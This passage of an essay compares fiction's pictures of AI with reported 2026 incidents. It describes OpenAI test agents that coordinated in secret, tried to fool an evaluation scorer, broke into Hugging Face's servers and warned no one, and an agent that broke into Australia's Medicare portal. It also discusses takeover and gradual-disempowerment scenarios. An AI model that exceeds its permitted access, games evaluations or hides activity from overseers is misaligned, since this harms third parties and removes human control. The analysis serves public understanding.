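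Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) comes close to this picture. Theodore Twombly falls in love with Samantha, an operating system who talks to him through an earpiece. Late in the film he asks how many others she is talking to at that moment, and she says 8,316. He asks whether she is in love with any of them, and she says 641. The scene is painful because Theodore had assumed that Samantha was only with him.

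In Spike Jonze's *Her*, Samantha talks with 8,316 other people while she talks with Theodore, but she is still one individual. She knows about all her conversations and tries to explain to him how she can love so many people. A present-day chatbot couldn't say from its own experience how many others it was talking to, because an instance has no access to the others' conversations. If Samantha worked like that, there would be 8,317 of her, and the one Theodore loved would know only him. She might truthfully tell him that she had never spoken to anyone else, so Jonze would have no confession and Theodore would have no obvious reason to feel betrayed.

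### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many instances that were supposed to work alone began working together. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

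OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work in isolation. About 95 percent of the agents that later joined the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

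Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents found they could leave messages on a shared internal service for installing software. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task began posting there and soon asked for ideas. Other agents found the messages, and their recorded reasoning is full of excitement. "We've found other agents!" one wrote. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

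The agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks. The one that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It chose a similar name and asked for the first agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of its findings so that the newcomer could take over the research, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

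By then the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not examine that record, and they could have submitted their answers immediately for full marks.

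Some agents hoped that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had information about the scorer or records of earlier attempts at the tasks. On 11 July they broke into its servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. The agents obtained some private data and credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

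Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Other agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own systems, where a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

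The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their fellow agents, with many showing more than one. The interest in the scorer fits METR's view of the main motive. The figures are rough because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the reasons and had no time to check its work closely. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

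*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, remarks that readers would have dismissed the events of the hack as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as fiction. The events would also be hard to film, because there are 1,200 characters with names like PHASEONE10841, the leading ones vanish partway through for no known reason, and the whole plot depends on a check that didn't exist.

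### Who did it?

Someone who imagines a single character will ask what "the AI" wanted, but that is hard to answer for the July agents. Training had given their model certain tendencies. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and systems, and serious cases of unauthorised communication, became more common during one of the training runs behind it. Each agent also had its own task and budget, and the group had projects that no agent's original instructions mentioned.

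These aims could conflict, because some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn something. One agent with a large budget left wondered whether ending its run for "the team" would waste its own chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably close to zero anyway. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company, but it carried on after a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

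A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. A third vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the second dropped it. All three were probably instances of the same research model, on the same message board in the same week.

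People who think of an AI as one individual also expect to find one machine to switch off. The coordinators' disappearance slowed the attack but didn't end it, and a project could continue after the agent that began it was gone, as PHASEONE10841's did. OpenAI's rebuild of the shared service at the start of July had already wiped an earlier message board, which agents had been using since May, but agents had started a new one by 8 July. These agents couldn't read the old messages, but OpenAI notes that their model had gone through training while the earlier board existed.

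OpenAI could stop everything because it controlled the runs and the research model's weights. It began shutting down the runs on 19 July and later locked the model away. But for eleven days its security staff didn't know there was a group to shut down. In late June, after agents had used the earlier board during another run of the same test, on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop it.

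The search for one culprit has a similar problem, though the law can still hold one company responsible. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* objects to the word "rogue" for the July agents, which earned no money and ran only on computers that other people paid for. It adds that existing law focuses on whoever deployed the system. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these accusations, but it doesn't have to identify one AI as the culprit to do so.

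People can also blame a single culprit for unrelated events. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports on failures that November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, said on Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, might be responsible. Mullin was 98 percent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks, and he described them as unrelated. The aviation failure followed the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity.

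### When copies act as one

Still, copies of one model may behave so similarly that treating them as one agent is a fair approximation, and the July incident gives this view a good deal of support. Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. They suggest that the agents implicitly shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. PHASEONE10841 started a message board without knowing that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart.

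The agents were most alike in failing to warn anyone. The investigators searched about 1,300 records for any agent that tried to warn a person about what the others were doing, and found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. Someone who had predicted that "the AI" wouldn't warn anyone would have been right about every copy.

However, some of this agreement came from the agents communicating with each other, as it would in a crowd of people. The share of established agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent showed that the attack could work. The group also included two different models, so it wasn't simply one model acting in many places.

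The agents also got in one another's way. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted in another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which would have been unnecessary if they had shared one mind. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) calls the agents a "society" with its own dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. That description explains the quarrels better than treating the agents as a single villain does, but few human societies have members so similar to one another.

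How similarly the copies of a model behave matters for safety. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of doing something harmful. If the copies behave independently, about ten will do it, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 20,000. If they all behave identically, there is a 99 percent chance that none will and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but independent copies can guard against one another, since about 990 of them are likely to be well behaved. Identical copies can't, because if one does harm, they all do. The investigators faced this difficulty when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

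Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) imagines minds between these extremes. Its narrator was once the AI of a starship, the *Justice of Toren*, and controlled thousands of human bodies. In the chapters set in that period, the narrator says "I" while standing guard in one place and talking to an officer in another. When the signals between the bodies fail, each has to act alone. The ruler of the empire, Anaander Mianaai, also has thousands of bodies. They have split into factions that are secretly at war, so one may give an order that another opposes.

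Leckie still gives the reader one person to follow. The other half of the novel takes place about twenty years later. The ship has been destroyed, and a single body survives under the name Breq, with one memory and a plan for revenge.

"Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, has no such hero. It is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first working computer copy of a human brain, which scientists made in 2031 from a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo. People have since duplicated the copy on an enormous scale and put the duplicates to work. Each one wakes at the same point in Acevedo's life and knows nothing about the others. Operators have learned what to tell a duplicate when it wakes so that it will cooperate. The duplicates become less useful over the decades as their knowledge goes out of date.

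Acevedo is a copied person, whereas developers train an AI model on data. But his duplicates are much like a model's instances. Each has a fixed starting point, opening instructions and no knowledge of anything after a certain date. The duplicates are valuable because they react to the same treatment in nearly the same way, so the operators can plan as if he were a single worker. Each duplicate still lives its working life separately and doesn't know how many there have been.

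## The screen needs something to show, so the AI gets a body

qntm could write about Miguel Acevedo's duplicates in the form of an encyclopedia entry because readers don't need to look at anyone. A film director has to fill a screen for two hours, and a working AI looks like racks of computers in a warehouse, whether the software is translating a recipe or breaking into a bank. So the director gives the camera a face or an object to look at. The other actors need someone to play against, which is a reason to make the AI a role for an actor. If the AI is dangerous, the audience has to see the danger coming, so it gets hands, weapons or an army. These are all reasonable choices, and they turn software into a humanoid robot.

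The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts. It concludes that visual storytelling "requires bodies", and that the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to give it human form. It also gives two other reasons why people imagine AI in human form. People in the West think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, such as gods and angels, as human too. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, so a robot translator looks like a human one made of metal. Film therefore strengthens a much older habit, since Homer's *Iliad* already has golden servants that look like living girls.

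A robot's body doesn't have to be frightening. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's press release for the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly, pudgy robot cat of Japanese comics. When a fictional robot is menacing, it is mainly because the story needs conflict.

### HAL's eye and the Terminator's skeleton

In early drafts of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's AI was a walking robot called Socrates. In the finished film the AI is HAL, a glowing red lens on wall panels in many parts of the ship, with the calm voice of the actor Douglas Rain. The lens largely serves as HAL's face. Kubrick can cut to it while an astronaut is talking, so that HAL seems to listen, and he can show a room from HAL's position through a fisheye lens. When Bowman and Poole talk in the pod, the sound stops and the camera moves between their lips, so viewers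 realise that HAL is lip-reading without anyone saying so.

HAL uses a body to kill Poole, steering an empty pod towards him with its mechanical arms stretched out. But when HAL kills the three hibernating astronauts, the audience sees only flat lines on the monitors and the words "Life functions terminated". This is a realistic picture of lethal software, since a program that controls medical equipment doesn't need hands. Kubrick could film the deaths this way because the audience already knew HAL by his red lens and could tell he was responsible.

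HAL's lens is a less realistic way to show surveillance. Bowman and Poole know where HAL's eyes are and try to hide from him, but a program that reads a company's email gives no sign of it. Pixar later gave a similar red eye to the autopilot in *WALL-E*, which two Associated Press critics call "very HAL-like" in ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026).

James Cameron began *The Terminator* (1984) with an image rather than a theory about AI. He has said that while ill in Rome, he dreamt of a metal torso dragging itself out of a fire. Skynet, the film's AI, is never shown. A soldier from the future explains it in a few lines, and the audience sees a single assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger until fire burns off its flesh and leaves a steel skeleton with red eyes.

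In the script of *The Terminator*, the machine looks human so that it can get into the survivors' hiding places, but Cameron cast a champion bodybuilder, who would stand out in any crowd. He has admitted that the casting made no sense, and said that audiences don't mind as long as they like what they see. Disguise also can't explain the skeletons at the start of *Terminator 2*, which have no skin but still walk on two legs and fire rifles.

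In *Terminator 3* the heroes learn that Skynet is a program running on ordinary computers around the world, with no central core to destroy. This description is much closer to real software, but it takes up only a few lines near the end, after a long fight with a robot in the form of a woman. The next films gave Skynet itself a human face, Helena Bonham Carter's in *Terminator Salvation* (2009) and Matt Smith's in *Terminator Genisys* (2015).

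### What radio, prose and games can leave unseen

An AI on the radio needs only a voice. In the BBC's radio comedy *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1978), the depressed robot Marvin was an actor's voice with some electronic effects. For the 1981 television version, the BBC had to build him a metal suit and put a second actor inside it.

Prose writers don't even need to give an AI a voice. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), one global system feeds people, houses them and lets them talk to one another. Its worm-like repair devices attack two people on the surface, but the main disaster is the breakdown of the whole system. The computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has no human body either, but when it has to lead a revolution on television, it invents a man and broadcasts his picture.

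Games can leave out the AI's body because players have something to do even when there is little to look at. In Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player takes the role of an AI whose job is to make paperclips, and the screen shows mostly text, numbers and buttons. The player ends human control of the world by clicking one of the buttons.

### From the cinema to the news

Editors have the same problem as directors and less time to solve it. A story about a language model usually needs a picture, and editors short of time and money take familiar ones from stock libraries. According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets illustrated stories about AI safety with the Terminator in 2018. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher compares putting a robot above a story about language models to illustrating an article on apples with a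 pear, but she doesn't blame journalists, because the libraries offer little else. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes pictures of military AI that show humanoids with angry faces holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons and marching like soldiers.

*Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), a guide based on discussions with over 100 people who make or use pictures of AI, lists eight things to avoid, including white robots, glowing brains, falling computer code, the colour blue and copies of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand. The guide recommends pictures that are specific to the technology, include the people who make or use it, and show "what the technology can do, and nothing more". A story about medical AI, for example, should not have a picture of a humanoid with a stethoscope.

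This is good advice for illustrating an existing product, but it works less well for stories about risk, which are often about things that haven't happened yet. Dihal and Duarte also object that humanlike pictures suggest an AI acts independently, when people are responsible for what it does. They are right about responsibility, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face chose a target that nobody had given them, so drawing AI as a passive tool would also misrepresent that story.

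### How often the robots appear

For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues collected 589 illustrated articles about AI from six German national newspapers and magazines and recorded the objects in all 818 pictures. The articles were published in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

| Share of all objects in the pictures | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
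|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

The people were usually those the article was about. A picture can contain several objects, so these figures are not shares of pictures. The 668 later pictures contained 67 robots, so at most about one picture in ten had a robot in it. Robots had become rarer, but 97 percent of them were humanoid, up from 80 percent in 2019, so they looked even less like the software in the articles.

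The study covers only serious newspapers in one country, and it ends before developers began selling agents widely. Other counts differ. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort pictures from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that it found robots to be the most common type of picture, increasingly so between 2015 and 2019, but they criticize it for not listing all the outlets. They also cite Kong (2019), who found people in 72 percent of the AI pictures in the *New York Times* and 85 percent in *China Daily*.

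Robots may be more common when the story is about danger. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German articles on the risks of AI published from January to September 2024, reports that journalists still illustrate the subject with androids and computer code. They can illustrate a story about a company with a photograph of its chief executive, but they can't photograph a disaster that hasn't happened. The study looked at selected articles, so it doesn't show how common these images are.

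Tania Duarte, who co-wrote the guide, said in Capacity Media's *AI's image problem* that pictures in major publications have improved a great deal. She thinks they are getting worse on small YouTube channels and blogs, whose owners use AI image generators. The generators learn from existing pictures, so they tend to reproduce the old robots.

### Whose face the machine gets

A film may need to give its AI a face, but the plot usually doesn't require that face to be white or beautiful. Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that English-speaking Western culture mostly imagines intelligent machines as White. They cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match different human skin tones. Between 53 and 70 percent of participants assigned the robot the race that matched its colour, and 7 to 20 percent said that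 race didn't apply.

For evidence about AI in particular, they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020. The top results included two pictures with human hands and two with humanoid robots, all of them white. Four pictures are weak evidence, but their film examples are stronger. These include the Terminator, Ava in *Ex Machina* and the artificial people of *Blade Runner*. White actors also voice HAL and Samantha, who have no bodies.

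The simplest explanation is that White film-makers treat White as the default. Cave and Dihal think this isn't enough, because the same industry gave its alien villains other races. Ming the Merciless, the space emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, although a White actor played him in the 1936 serial. Cave and Dihal suggest that White writers associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so they imagine a machine that might surpass humanity as White. This fits the examples, but it is an interpretation, as they acknowledge.

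Park (2021) replies in *More than Skin Deep* that whiteness takes many forms and that gender changes its meaning. In *Ex Machina*, for example, Ava looks White and outwits everyone, while Kyoko looks Asian, never speaks and serves the meals. Cave and Dihal answer in *Race and AI* that this variety is not diversity, because White machines can play almost any part while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

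The Royal Society notes that film robots tend to be either very muscular men or conventionally beautiful women. In *Ex Machina*, the plot gives a reason for Ava's looks, since Nathan designs her face to attract Caleb, but that doesn't explain all the other robots. When the plot doesn't need a robot to look a certain way, its looks tell us more about the people who chose them than about AI.

### Danger without a body

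People who picture AI as an armed robot expect physical violence in one place, where someone could run away or fight back. The attack on Hugging Face didn't happen in one place like that. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (September 2026), a science correspondent compared the attack with *Ex Machina* because in both cases nobody knew what the machines were thinking. The comparison is fair, but Ava is one robot in one house, and Caleb could have kept her locked in.

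The same picture can also make people too confident. Somebody who thinks of danger as a robot with a gun may decide that a chatbot is harmless because it has no body, even though software can do physical damage through equipment that people have connected to it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It contained no AI, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

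The Royal Society warned in 2018 that humanoid robots could distract from weak digital infrastructure, biased decisions and loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into gripping stories. Data centres also get little attention on screen, although governments can find and inspect them.

Robot bodies also encourage people to confuse intelligence with human shape. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The program couldn't pick up a piece, so Aja Huang, a member of the team, sat opposite Lee and placed the stones.

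### Robots and drones that exist

Some of this criticism is becoming dated, because companies now sell humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Humanoids are still a small share of the world's robots, though. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in factories in 2024, most of them mechanical arms.

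Companies that build humanoid robots have a practical reason for the human shape, since stairs, doors and tools are designed for human bodies. But films also influence the designs. Tesla presented its Optimus robots in 2024 at an event called "We, Robot", and Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot*, jokingly asked Elon Musk to give him his designs back. So the arrival of humanoid robots is only weak evidence that film-makers foresaw them.

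Armed drones are much more common. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. On NPR, the host Scott Detrow said that AI is taking over more and more of the drones in that war, which makes him think of *The Terminator*. Human pilots still steer most of the drones by video, but on some models software takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Physical violence by machines is therefore a real danger, but these machines have four propellers and a camera and don't look like soldiers.

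Bodies also matter to larger risks. A hostile AI without robots would need people to run power stations and repair computers, so it would have a reason to keep some people alive. That reason becomes weaker as robots can do more of the work.

A body can also help an audience care about a machine, but the body doesn't have to look human. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short cartoon of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. They asked 34 people to describe it, and all but one talked about the shapes as if they were alive. Many saw a bully chasing a couple. Christopher Nolan relied on the same tendency in *Interstellar* (2014), whose robot TARS is a set of metal slabs with no face. TARS makes jokes and drops into a black hole to help the crew.

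## Plots need a clock, so catastrophe is sudden and the fight is long

A timetable lets the audience know when to be afraid. The best-known one in AI fiction is Skynet's, which the reprogrammed Terminator recites to Sarah Connor in *Terminator 2*. Within three years, he says, Cyberdyne will become the largest supplier of military computers. Its computers will fly uncrewed stealth bombers with a perfect record, and Congress will pass a bill to fund Skynet. The system goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from people. At 2:14 a.m. Eastern Time on 29 August, it becomes self-aware. In the first film, the soldier Kyle Reese says that it then "decided our fate in a microsecond".

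The war that follows lasts 32 years, until Skynet loses in 2029. That is about a billion seconds, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> times as long as the microsecond Skynet took to decide to start it.

Neither the sudden catastrophe nor the long fight is absurd by itself, since a machine can think quickly and still have to wait for factories to build its weapons. The microsecond is an exaggeration by present standards, because a language model typically needs thousands of microseconds to produce a single word, but a few seconds would be just as frightening. Still, so many stories pair an instant catastrophe with a very long fight that the pattern needs explaining.

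### Why a plot needs both

Syd Field's *Screenplay* divides a two-hour film into about thirty minutes of set-up, sixty of confrontation and thirty of resolution. Near the end of the set-up, an incident has to turn the story in a new direction. A machine that wakes up at a particular minute does this well. If Skynet had developed faults over several years, viewers would wonder why nobody fixed them, and the story would be about the engineers and committees who tried. A date also gives the heroes a deadline, as in *Terminator 2*, where Sarah Connor knows when the missiles will launch.

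The fight, by contrast, has to be long, because heroes need time to fail, find allies and try again. A war of three decades lets John Connor grow from a boy into a general. Cameron shows only glimpses of that war, and the chase in *The Terminator* takes a few days, but the chase depends on a war long enough for people to have nearly won.

This arrangement leaves little room for the three years before the awakening. In that time the armed forces hand one job after another to computers because the computers do each job perfectly, and nobody has to be a fool or a traitor for this to happen. This may be the most realistic part of the story, but it gets only a few lines of dialogue. When NPR discussed killer-AI films in September 2026, the programme played the line about the awakening at 2:14 a.m. and left out the lines about the bombers.

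### How fast AI might overtake people

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence on the world goes from small to overwhelming. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano, who has led AI safety research at OpenAI, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than any past growth of the world economy, and Bostrom would probably class it as moderate.

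Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. Yudkowsky expects hardly any warning. He has said he mainly expects economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until everybody drops dead within seconds. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive. Tom Davidson, who has modelled the question in detail, falls between these views. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman systems will follow within another year. The article describes this pace as gradual but still frightening.

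The most widely quoted measure of current AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using METR's stricter 80 percent horizon. By then the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

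Going from 16 hours to a working month of 170 hours requires about 3.4 doublings. If the trend continues, that would take ten months at the fastest of these rates, fourteen at the middle one and two years at the slowest.

The figures don't settle the dispute about takeoff either. Christiano would expect steady doubling, but it favours his view only slightly, because Yudkowsky expects the break to come later and can accept steady doubling too. World output hasn't yet come near a four-year doubling, so takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun. It might also begin abruptly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years without much effect on the economy, and that output would jump once AI could do nearly everything.

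Both ends of this range are hard to film. If Yudkowsky is right, a realistic film would show people going about their lives until it abruptly ended. Even a three-day takeover would give the heroes little time to learn what was happening, let alone raise an army. If AI took fifty years to displace people, the story would not fit into two hours. A war film needs something like Bostrom's moderate takeoff, in which events move fast enough to frighten people but slowly enough for them to respond. This pace suits films, but that doesn't make it unlikely, and Davidson's three years fall within the moderate range.

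AI systems could also improve gradually, as Christiano expects, and still take control suddenly once they were strong enough, just as an army can grow for decades and then seize a government in one night. A writer who shows a sudden attack therefore isn't necessarily assuming the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expects.

### A loss of control with no decisive scene

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorts disasters partly by speed. A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction, which he calls the most obvious kind. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation survives but gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value. His main example is competition, in which those who spend some of their resources on unproductive pleasures grow a little more slowly than rivals who don't, until the rivals own nearly everything. He explains one bang, a badly programmed superintelligence, in a few sentences,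 but uses an eleven-step appendix to explain the whimper.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar loss could start with ordinary business decisions, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by the machines. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they can't run without them, a less visible reason that Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of its output goes to workers, so firms mostly make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers.

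AI that does the same work more cheaply would weaken all of these ties. A firm that insists on human staff would lose business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states with large oil revenues. Citizens could ask the government to share the new wealth, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

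Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Relative disempowerment is hard to dramatise. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how well the present economy serves people who have money to spend. Suppose a film showed a café chain letting software choose its suppliers, a shipping company letting software set its routes, and a trade ministry letting software draft the import rules. Each scene would end with cheaper coffee. The software might even draft the rules better, and the minister could still win the next election. Nobody in the film would have reason to be afraid, and no scene would show the moment when people lost control.

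*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process that involves many agents and has no single defining event, though a critical event at the end may turn accumulated weakness into a catastrophe. A film-maker would naturally choose to show that event, and the audience would mistake it for the cause.

Stories about a gradual loss of control to AI tend to start after the change is complete. Asimov's Machines already run the economy when "The Evitable Conflict" begins, and the passengers in *WALL-E* have been idle for centuries. These stories show what it is like to have lost control but leave out how it happened. Long novels can show gradual change. Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* (1901) follows a merchant family's decline over four generations, through dinners, weddings and bad investments, none of which ruins the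 family by itself. But the book has hundreds of pages in which to do this, and its readers can see one family getting poorer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are unlikely because they leave out conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and ignore the feedback that would slow the slide, counting only the feedback that makes it worse. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology means as well as to what it does. He cites the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

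Jedlička bases his complaint on sociology and the history of technology, though a film producer might say the same about a script. Real societies have plenty of conflict, even if plots exaggerate it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion, and that those who held out would fall behind. Resistance might therefore fail, but somebody would probably try. A realistic story of gradual disempowerment would then include strikes, elections and broken promises, all of which a writer can use. The hard part would be showing that people could win several of these fights and still lose control.

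### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident shows how events unfold outside fiction. An OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later released.

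| Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 0 | The agent gets into the portal (it is still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 | OpenAI emails an address that receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 | Government security staff find the email |
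| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |
| 6 October | 109 | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | 157 | The government releases almost 100 pages of messages |

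OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It then found that it could make the Medicare server run its instructions without a password. It read parts of the program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered this only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review billions of earlier agent runs.

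A scriptwriter could keep the hour of the breach, which is close to Skynet's, but would need someone awake to notice it. The real portal raised no alarm, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at the hearing that Australia might never have found the breach without the company's email. The stakes would also have to be higher. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and the agent took health statistics and file names, whereas on screen it would take the nation's medical records. It would also need a personality, which Albanese began to give it when he said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

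A thriller's largest change would be to the timeline, with the breach, its discovery and the call to the prime minister all fitted into one night. But the delay angered Australia most. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in the government, and its email then sat unread for a day and a half. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical people. A film without the delay would still show a clever machine, but it would leave out how slowly the organisations around it acted.

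A courtroom drama would need to rewrite the hearing as well, because such dramas depend on the two sides disagreeing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes a "nondescript room" in the New South Wales parliament building. Sam Altman declined to attend, and Kwon opened with an apology, called the breach "not super sophisticated" and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

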